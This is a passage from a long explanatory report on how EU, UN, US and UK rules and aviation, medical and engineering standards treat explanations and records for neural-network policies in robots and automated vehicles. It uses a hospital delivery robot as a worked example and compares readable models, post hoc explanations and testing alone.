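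The difference between the two retention periods could hamper a slow investigation. If an authority asks for the records fourteen months after a collision, the maker may still have the record of which version of the network was running but have deleted the data on what the network did.

The Regulation does not specify what "decision-making" data from a neural network should contain. If a robot works eight hours a day and stores ten camera images a second, at 0.1 megabytes each, a year of recordings takes up about 10.5 terabytes. Storing only twenty readings and commands ten times a second, at four bytes each, takes up about 8.4 gigabytes a year. The smaller file might show that the robot registered no person at 10:42, but without the image, nobody could run the network again to find out why. A maker could compromise by storing images only around hard stops and collisions, and compact readings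 the rest of the time.

Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software when they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "understandable to humans". A file of weights does not fit this definition, so an authority that receives the code for a neural policy may find out how the network is built but almost nothing about what the network has learned.

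### When a learned policy needs outside assessment

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists exceptions. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories. One category covers safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body has to assess only the learned system. Whether these rules cover the delivery robot's network depends on whether it ensures a safety function and whether its behaviour is self-evolving.

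The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The speeds in the hospital example suggest that the network performs such a function when it slows the robot, even if its maker says that the network only navigates and the laser scanner provides the safety. Suppose the network fails to slow the robot, which is driving at 1 metre per second towards a nurse who is walking towards it at 1.4. When the scanner cuts the power half a metre from her, they are about 0.2 seconds from meeting. If the robot brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared, it is still moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it hits her. If the network had already slowed it to 0.3 metres per second, it would have stopped before she reached it.

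The network's slowing therefore reduces the risk of injury, and a failure to slow raises it. To treat the network as ordinary navigation software, a maker would need to fit a longer-range scanner or stronger brakes, or lower the top speed. The hospital might welcome any of these changes, since its protection would then depend less on the network. Similarly, the amended AI Act treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only convenience or efficiency.

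The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear, because the Machinery Regulation does not define it. Cristal Standards (2025), in a trade blog, favours a broad reading that covers a trained network even if it stops learning before sale, because it evolved during training and the unpredictability that worried legislators remains. This is one commentator's interpretation, and parts of the Regulation suggest a narrower one. Annex III requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life cycle and refers to a machine's "learning phase". Both phrases fit a robot that continues to learn after sale better than one with fixed weights.

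If a network with fixed weights does not count as "self-evolving", its maker avoids compulsory outside assessment in this category, the duty to communicate "what and why", and the one-year record of safety decisions. The AI requirements due in 2028 might not apply to it either, because the AI Act treats AI in products as high-risk only where a law requires third-party assessment. A broad reading that includes fixed-weight networks makes more sense for safety, because a robot that learned to slow for dark clothing is equally dangerous whether or not its weights can still change. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a maker would be wise to ask a notified body early and keep the records anyway.

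### Automated driving under the UN rules

The main new rules for road vehicles come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle-regulation documents, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The regulation is written for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries with other systems, but it takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

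Regulation No. 185 will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted, and enter into force, after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties objected. UN News (2026) had reported in June that it would probably enter into force in about a month.

Both texts require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's legal commentary *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must support this with a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car yields to people crossing at night, argue that it has tested the relevant combinations of lighting, speed and clothing, and submit results from simulation, test tracks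 and public roads. The authority reviews the case and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of company processes for finding and reducing risks from design through to use on the road. Authorities audit these processes, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An audit might check who investigates a near miss, who can halt the fleet and how engineers test an update. A company could pass the audit while its network relied on an undiscovered shortcut, so the audit cannot replace evidence about the network itself.

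After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety-relevant occurrences, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a paper in October 2026 on indicators that could support this monitoring. The Commission tested them on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. Such an indicator could alert an authority that a fleet follows other cars too closely, but finding out why would take a separate investigation.

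The published outlines of the UN rules include no duty to explain the network's reasoning. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the draft guidance on the rules covers safety cases, simulation, interactions with users, confirmatory tests and reporting, and introduces no new obligations. The summary does not mention explaining how a network reaches a decision. WP.29 was due to consider this guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for WP.29's June 2027 session.

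An authority can still obtain an explanation indirectly through the safety case. A manufacturer that claims its car slows for wheelchair users because the network recognises them needs evidence that the network does so and that this is why the car slows. Enough varied tests may be sufficient if the manufacturer claims only that the car slows. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to limit their claims about how the network works, and an authority that wants to know more will have to request that information.

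Some governments consider the present rules incomplete for end-to-end networks. In a paper of October 2026, Japan noted that people have little insight into how such systems make decisions, and that engineers may struggle to reproduce their behaviour and investigators to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and finally draft amendments. The proposal does not yet oblige manufacturers to explain anything.

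In the same month, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an AI management system under which authorities would check how a company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors models in use. This would avoid tests for particular products and new approvals for updated models, which would suit a field where networks change every few months. But Japan's concern about root causes would remain, because an investigator cannot learn why a car failed to brake from a well-documented development process.

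Under a smaller proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a car that breaks off the procedure for handing control back to a person would have to tell that person promptly and say why. The reason might be that the driver was not paying attention. Ordinary software can report this truthfully if it is what checks the driver's attention, which is much easier than reporting why a neural network chose a steering angle.

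The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users during its lifetime. Approval authorities or their technical services then assess the specifications.

### Vehicle law in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, it also asked the public to comment on the draft UN text, partly to help decide how the text might relate to future domestic rules.

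NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management, testing and data recording, but none on explaining a network's decisions. Even if NHTSA added one, the law would not require manufacturers to follow it.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle in advance to drive itself, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes it an offence to give false safety information or, in certain circumstances, to withhold it. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm rather than assign blame. The inspectors could ask a company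 what it knows about a network's behaviour, but the Act does not guarantee that the company will know the cause. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Duties, recipients, evidence and dates

The table covers the duties most relevant to the hospital robot and to automated vehicles. Aviation and medical devices have rules of their own.

| Duty | Recipient | Evidence | Date |
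|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision: AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision in an Annex III area | Account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; high-risk classification from 2 December 2027 |
| Inform the user: AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployer and the people who oversee the system | Instructions, and means to interpret, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, Section A |
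| Keep records: AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Maker, deployer and authorities | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Same dates as Articles 13 and 14 |
| Prove safety: AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation | Same dates as Articles 13 and 14 |
| Inform the user: Machinery Regulation | Operators and the purchasing organisation | Planned actions and reasons, for self-evolving machines; instructions on residual risks, for all machines | 20 January 2027 |
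| Keep records: Machinery Regulation | National authority that makes a reasoned request | Safety decision data for one year, for self-evolving machines; software version log for five years | 20 January 2027 |
| Prove safety: Machinery Regulation | Notified body | Assessment of self-evolving, learned safety functions | 20 January 2027 |
| New AI duties for machinery | Depends on the Commission's text | Requirements that reflect AI Act Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | By 2 August 2028 |
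| Prove safety and keep records: UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval authority | Safety case, audited management system, tests, stored data and in-service reports | End of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of parties object |
| Prove safety: UK Automated Vehicles Act | Government | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
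| Prove safety: US voluntary guidance | NHTSA and the public | Possibly a safety case; no obligation | Comments until 31 July 2027 |

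## What aviation guidance, medical device rules and technical standards ask for

The laws on machinery and road vehicles specify little about what an explanation should contain. Aviation guidance, US medical device guidance and several technical standards are more detailed. None of them binds the maker of the hospital's delivery robot, but the hospital can copy their wording into its contract. It should first check whether a robot that gives false explanations could still satisfy that wording.

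### Why aviation engineers want explanations

Aviation authorities approve conventional software largely by checking how engineers developed it from written requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) is a white paper from a working group in Toulouse that included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. It explains that learned components are different because data, rather than programmed instructions, largely determine what they do. An engineer can trace a speed limit in conventional software to a line of code and the requirement behind it, but a neural policy has no line of code that sets the limit.

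The group describes three errors that training can introduce. For the delivery robot, an approximation error means the network is too simple to represent the right relation between images and speeds. An estimation error means the training data are a poor sample, for example because they show few wheelchair users. An optimisation error means training settled on worse weights than the data allowed. Any of these could make the robot fail to slow for a man in a wheelchair. Each needs a different repair, but a failed test does not show which one occurred.

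In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues list explainability among seven main challenges, which also include robustness and data quality. They consider only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only systems that finish learning before they enter service. Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the paper and later wrote the agency's guidance, which cites the white paper on who needs explanations.

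### EASA's objectives for developers, certifiers and investigators

That guidance is a concept paper, and EASA published its second version, Issue 02, in March 2024. It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The paper has one set of objectives for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and another for crew, air traffic controllers and other users.

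A company should list which engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations and what expertise they have (objective EXP-01), and then what they need the explanations for (EXP-02). At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. The company should also document its explanation methods (EXP-03), although it could formally meet this objective with a method that gives wrong explanations. EASA mentions saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and inputs that strongly activate part of a network, but only as illustrations, because it expects research to produce better methods.

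Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 are easier to test. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output and monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. Suppose the delivery robot reports 1,000 times that it is 90% confident the path is clear. The path should be clear about 900 of those times. If it is clear only 700 times, the reported confidence is too high. But these checks would not expose a network that slows for floor mats instead of people. A corridor with both a nurse and a mat is a normal input, and the network may be rightly confident that it should slow there.

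The company should provide a way to record and retrieve the data investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards (EXP-09). The data should let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify unexpected behaviour and determine when communication with the user deteriorated. Recording should start no later than the system does, and an aircraft's memory unit should survive a crash.

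EASA also describes everyday uses of such records by the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its own safety, and by the company that built it, to check whether conditions have drifted from those it assumed. A hospital could likewise count the robot's hard stops each week, and the maker could check whether new lighting has made the corridors look different from the training images.

### EASA's objectives for crew

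The company should work out which of the system's outputs the user needs explained (EXP-10). Explanations should be clear (EXP-11) and help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12), for example by stating the decision's goal or the source of the data. The amount of detail should suit the situation and the user's expertise (EXP-13), and users should be able to adjust it if the system allows customisation (EXP-14).

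Explanations should also come at the right time (EXP-15) and be available on request (EXP-16). For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. But in a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. Training should cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar conditions (EXP-18), and users should be warned of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act (EXP-19).

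Only EXP-17 directly concerns whether the explanation is correct. It requires the company to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA names five attributes of a good explanation for users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It suggests how a company could show compliance for the first four, but not for validity. A certifier could reject a false explanation under EXP-17, but would first have to agree with the company on how to test validity.

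The need for explanations to users also depends on how much authority the system has. EASA requires nothing new for a system that only improves the information on a display (Level 1A). Explanations become necessary when a system recommends a diversion route (Level 1B) or acts under a person's full oversight (Level 2). At Level 3A, one person on the ground might manage several drones and override one when necessary, and that person still needs some information. At Level 3B nobody supervises the system, so EASA sees no need for explanations to users. Engineers, certifiers and investigators are expected to need explanations at every level.

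By analogy, the delivery robot would be at Level 3A if remote staff watched the fleet and at Level 3B if nobody did. If the hospital dismissed the remote staff, it would no longer need to provide explanations to users, but the corridor would be no safer. A nurse who meets the robot would not count as a user at either level, so a hospital that copies this scheme should extend it to bystanders.

EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, as the laser scanner does for the delivery robot. Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level according to how serious a failure would be. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only below the two most demanding levels, A and B, and will reconsider this limit as it gains experience.

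### The status of EASA's texts in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance that companies can use to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. EASA published a first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07 (a notice of proposed amendment), on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade article, lists explainability among the proposal's subjects and reports that the requirements depend on a system's authority and its impact on safety.

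The proposal would create a general framework, which EASA must then connect to the existing rules for each field of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would make this connection.

EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Both additions matter for robots, because many work without constant supervision and some learn their policies through reinforcement learning. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.

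### US guidance on medical devices

Medical device rules would apply to a surgical robot but probably not to the delivery robot, because it does not diagnose or treat anyone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025, is draft guidance marked "Not for Implementation" and contains only nonbinding recommendations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* noted at the time that the FDA might revise the draft in response to an executive order on AI from President Trump.

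According to Greenberg Traurig, the draft recommends that makers' applications to market a device include a description of the device, evidence that it performs well and a plan for managing risks. The labelling should explain in clear language what the AI does, how to use it and what its limits are. One appendix contains an example of a model card, a short summary of a model and its performance, and another covers usability tests.

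The FDA also emphasises explainability. According to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, the agency wants a range of people, not only end users, to understand the device's architecture and logic and how to interpret its outputs. It focuses on information about the model, the user's experience and workflow, and labelling.

These recommendations mainly call for information about the device as a whole and evidence of its performance. For example, the maker of a surgical robot that stops its instrument near blood vessels could describe the network's architecture, report that the robot stopped in 995 of 1,000 tests and warn that it works less well during heavy bleeding. Surgeons would learn when to be careful, but not whether the network recognises vessels or just reacts to the colour red. A usability test could show that surgeons understand the robot's display, but the display might still give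 a false reason for stopping.

Performance claims have the advantage that others can check them without understanding the network. If the robot stops in only 900 of the next 1,000 comparable tests, the maker's figure was probably wrong.

### The hospital robot on the IEEE scale

IEEE, an international association of engineers, takes a different approach in its standard IEEE 7001-2021, which grades transparency. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group of recipients, from minimally acceptable to stringent. Winfield and colleagues published shortened versions of the levels for robots from the draft standard, including those for users and accident investigators:

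| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation presents the manual | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs with date and time |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
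| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Investigators receive tools to visualise the log |

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3, but a maker can offer any of the levels for users without the others. At each level, the assessor checks only whether the required feature is present. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading. The hospital should therefore specify a level for each group.

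Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to a fictional hospital cleaning robot. They require levels 1 and 2 for users and level 3 for investigators. They do not consider a log of reasons essential, because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. The delivery robot's policy is a trained neural network, so the hospital needs to consider the higher levels more carefully.

The maker could reach levels 1 and 2 for porters by giving them a manual and a simulated corridor where they can place people and watch the robot respond. Level 4 is also feasible. A porter could ask, "What would you do if someone in a wheelchair came out of the lift?", and the software could answer by running the network on a simulation of that scene. Staff could then check the answer by staging the same situation in a real corridor, which would also reveal errors in the simulation.

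They could not check a level 3 answer as directly, because it gives a reason for something the robot has already done. The hospital should therefore ask for levels 1, 2 and 4, and add level 3 only if the maker can show that the reasons are true.

The maker could reach level 2 for investigators by storing camera images, wheel speeds and commands. Level 3 also requires a log of high-level decisions, but an end-to-end network may output only speeds and steering angles, so the maker would have to define a decision such as "slow down" in terms of those numbers.

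Level 4 is riskier because the network does not output reasons for its actions, so a separate explanation method would have to generate them. An investigator might treat that method's guesses as facts because they appear beside measured speeds. The standard's drafters debated a similar problem, that automatically interpreting events can introduce errors into a report.

A better choice for the delivery robot is level 3 plus the data needed to run the network again: the images, the exact network version and any random numbers it used. Investigators could then remove the mat or the nurse from the image and see whether the speed changes. The robot would stay at level 3 even if the maker supplied excellent visualisation tools, because level 5 also requires the logged reasons introduced at level 4. Unlike the fictional cleaning robot's log, these images would contain personal data, so the hospital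 would have to restrict access to them.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and the European drafts

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It gives guidance on choosing explanation methods for different recipients and stages of a system's life (ISO/IEC, 2025). Danish Standards reissued the text in Denmark as an information document, *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025).

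The ISO/IEC specification's definitions matter to anyone who writes a contract, because both a rationale and a justification count as explanations if they are expressed in a form that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information that would be sufficient to make the decision, whether or not it affected what the system did. For example, "There is a person ahead" justifies slowing down even if the network reacted to a mat.

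ISO/IEC also allows an explanation to put ease of understanding above accuracy about how the system works. This may suit a loan applicant who wants to know what to change next time. But the hospital needs to know what makes the robot slow down, so its contract should require a "rationale" rather than an "explanation".

ISO/IEC uses "black box" to mean either a closed box, from which a program can obtain only the outputs, or an opaque box, whose workings people cannot readily understand. If a maker gives a hospital the network's weights, the box is no longer closed, but the hospital's staff may still not understand how the network works.

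The specification also defines behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The result depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Suppose a robot slows only for mats, but its maker explains that it slows for people. In 990 of 1,000 ordinary approaches, a person and a mat are either both present or both absent, so the explanation correctly predicts whether the robot slows. In the other ten, only one is present and the prediction is wrong. The explanation's accuracy is therefore 99% across all 1,000 approaches, but zero in a test that uses only those ten.

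CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting the delayed standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. The finished standards could have a legal effect that IEEE 7001 and TS 6254 lack on their own. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the requirements it covers. Under the transitional rule for machinery, this presumption could also help the delivery robot's maker. But a false explanation would fail only if the standards include a test for it, and Articles 13 and 14 of the Act, on transparency and oversight, do not set one.

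### Which texts a false explanation could fail

The robot that slows only for floor mats could display "Slowing for the person ahead" whenever it slows near someone. The message would be false, but it would pass any check that covers only clarity and timing.

| Text | Could the false message fail? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Yes, under EXP-17, if the certifier and the company agree on a test of validity | Issue 02 published as guidance; Issue 03 proposed |
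| FDA draft guidance | Only indirectly, if it makes the labelling or a performance claim wrong | Nonbinding draft of January 2025 |
| IEEE 7001 | Not at user level 3, which requires only that the robot can answer; possibly under the draft's general definition of transparency | Published standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Not as a justification; yes if the contract requires a rationale | Published guidance |
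| European standards for the AI Act | Depends on the final wording | In preparation |

IEEE 7001 is the least clear case. Winfield and colleagues report that the draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action. They add that this excludes false as well as deceptive information, so the maker could not defend the message by saying that it believed the message was true. An assessor who applied the definition strictly could reject the message even though the robot has the required "why" function. But the assessor would first need evidence that the message was false, and the draft does not specify how to obtain it.

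The hospital can close this gap by combining the texts in its contract. Besides limiting wrong predictions, the contract could require every displayed reason to be a rationale as ISO/IEC defines it, and cite EXP-17 for the duty to ensure validity. The staged approaches should then include some with only a person present and some with only a mat.

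## Choosing between a readable model, an explained network and testing alone

A robot maker can build a policy that people can read, keep a black-box network and explain it, or give no reasons and rely on test results. With a readable policy, the maker does not have to prove that a separate explanation is true. This choice should come first, because it affects which sensors the robot needs, what data to collect and what evidence the assessor will receive.

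Researchers disagree about which option is best when mistakes can hurt people. One difficult case is a robot that passes every test for the wrong reason. Suppose the hospital tests the delivery robot in its old wing, which has polished floors, and the robot slows in all 5,000 staged approaches. Its network has learned to respond to the reflection of people's legs in the floor. The new wing has carpet, which shows no reflections, so the robot may not slow for anyone there.

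### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models, which are often as accurate as black boxes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions considerably. Rudin also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of these, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.

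Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people cannot tell when. Rudin shares Sagar and colleagues' doubts about heat maps, and gives an example where the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. In the old wing, a heat map might highlight the floor around a nurse's feet, and an engineer could easily conclude that the robot had noticed the nurse.

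Rudin's first argument applies less clearly to robots. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box, but lists applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are often named quantities such as age or income rather than pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better in computer vision, but argues that designers can make even vision networks partly readable without losing accuracy.

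In the new wing, how well a readable policy worked would depend on its inputs. A decision tree that gets "distance to the nearest person" from a camera network could fail on carpet, because that network might also rely on reflections. A tree that uses distances from a laser scanner would work on either floor, but it would slow for laundry bins as well as people. If ten obstacles each forced the robot to drive three metres at 0.3 metres per second instead of 1, the trip would take 70 seconds longer, which many hospitals would accept.

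### Reliability without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London defends the opposite view, that accuracy matters more than explanation where people know little about underlying causes. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument that, because doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. A readable but less accurate system also harms patients whose illnesses it misses. Similarly, if the hospital chose a readable policy that hit more people than a network would, its choice would cause the additional injuries.

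Some critics have called the preference for readable medical AI over more accurate black boxes a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer a readable system, and that a more accurate black box does not help patients if clinicians refuse to use it.

The 5,000 successful approaches show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails in fewer than 0.06% of similar approaches, but they provide no evidence about carpet. Someone who relies on testing alone could reply that the hospital should approve the robot only for the old wing and test it again in the new one, where a few approaches on carpet would reveal the fault. However, this depends on someone realising that the floor matters. If cleaners switched to a matt polish in the old wing, people might not think to repeat the tests.

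Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also opposes a general requirement for AI to be explainable, but reaches a different conclusion about dangerous decisions. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, a parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Robbins's examples include software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. When the software misses a case, the caller is usually no worse off than without it, so Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone.

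Robbins would not let machine learning make decisions that need an explanation, including those that could cause harm. By this standard, hand-written rules should control how the robot drives near people, which is close to Rudin's position. The hospital depends on the network as well as the laser scanner, because the scanner alone acts too late to protect an approaching nurse. This answers an objection the maker could raise, that the network only adds to the scanner's protection, as the software adds to the operator's judgement.

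Robbins also describes a catch-22. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, people must already know which considerations should count, and if they know that, they could program those considerations directly instead of using machine learning. This is plausible for loans, where a bank can list debt and income, but less convincing for cameras. Engineers know that the robot should respond to people rather than reflections, so they can reject an explanation that shows it responding to a reflection, even though nobody can write a rule that reliably picks out people from pixel values.

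Buijsman challenges London by arguing that an accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, mostly because they stuck to their own answers when the AI disagreed. This result applies to a remote operator who receives advice, but not to a robot that acts alone.

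Buijsman's argument that people need to know why a system failed in order to correct it also applies to both. After a failure in the new wing, an engineer who did not know about the reflections might collect more training images in the old wing, which would not help. Buijsman admits that current explanation methods often fall short, and that people can sometimes guess the cause from the failures themselves, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

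### Explaining a network that performs too well to discard

Sagar and colleagues, who studied the wheeled robot that separated dark from light, take a third position, that black-box networks perform too well to discard, so people must explain them. They developed BaTCAVe to test which concepts influence a robot's actions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* supports explaining black-box networks in medicine. It accepts that such explanations only approximate a network's reasoning, but argues that they can still help people understand how the system behaves and help clinicians and AI reach more accurate decisions together.

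Explaining the network is a reasonable choice when the explanations, even approximate ones, guide the tests, but not when they replace them. For the robot in the old wing, a heat map that highlights the floor might prompt an engineer to lay a strip of carpet under a tester and see whether the robot still slows. If the explanation is wrong, she loses an hour, but if the assessor accepts it without such a test, people in the new wing could get hurt.

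### Training a decision tree to copy a network

Engineers can learn a readable policy from the start or copy a trained network into a readable form. Saulières lists 54 works that take the first route and 34 that take the second. A policy designed to be readable may still be only partly so. For example, *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) presents a navigation policy with an intermediate "behaviour mode" that people are meant to understand. In the paper's formulas, the action also depends directly on the network's internal encoding of the laser readings, so the mode alone does not explain the action. The system also has 600 if-then rules, but they estimate the value of actions during training and do not choose them.

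To copy a network, an engineer lets it drive and records its inputs and actions. A tree that splits on single pixels would be unreadable, so she describes each image with a few named quantities. Suppose she has recorded ten moments:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest person (metres) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
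| Door opening | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Network's action | slow | slow | slow | slow | keep | keep | slow | keep | keep | keep |

A training program tries different questions and counts how many actions each one gets wrong. "Is a door opening?" gets four wrong, because the network also slows four times when no door is opening. "Is the nearest person closer than 2.15 metres?" gets only one wrong, at 3.0 metres, and no other distance does better, so the program puts this question at the top of the tree. It then looks for another question within each branch. Beyond 2.15 metres, the door question accounts for the remaining slowdown, so the tree now copies all ten actions. Real programs usually use a finer measure than the number of errors, but they follow the same procedure.

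Next, the engineer lets the tree drive in simulation. Its mistakes lead it into situations the network never reached. She records what the network would have done there, adds these examples to the data and trains the tree again. After several rounds, she measures how often the tree and the network disagree on new recordings.

Like behavioural accuracy, an overall disagreement rate can hide a dangerous error. Suppose the two disagree in 100 of 10,000 new moments, or 1%. In most of the recordings the corridor is empty, and a person is within two metres in only 500 moments. In those 500, the results are:

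| | Tree slows | Tree keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network slows | 460 | 15 |
| Network keeps its speed | 25 | 0 |

Near people, the tree and the network disagree 8% of the time. If the network stays in control, an assessor who relies on the tree will expect the robot to slow in 25 moments when it does not. If the tree takes over, the robot will slow in those 25 moments but keep its speed in 15 others when the network would have slowed it.

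The chance of an error also grows over a trip. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 300 in a 30-second trip. If each had an independent 1% chance of disagreement, there would be a 95% chance of at least one disagreement during the trip. This figure is too high because real disagreements tend to cluster, but a cluster can be more dangerous because the robot may miss the same person for a whole second.

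Even a tree that always matches the network's output may be wrong about why the network acts as it does. In the old wing, everyone within 2.15 metres has a reflection, so a tree that uses the distance to a person could perfectly copy a network that responds to reflections. Rudin makes a similar point about courts, where a copy that uses race could closely match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race in the data. Staged approaches that separate people from the suspected cue, for example on carpet, would reveal the difference.

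### Readable descriptions of a protective filter

Engineers can put a protective filter, known as a shield, around the policy and explain only the shield instead of copying the whole policy. The shield blocks actions that carry too much risk and lets the network choose among the rest. A shield can be as hard to read as a network, because it is often a table with thousands of entries. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses small decision trees to describe shields.

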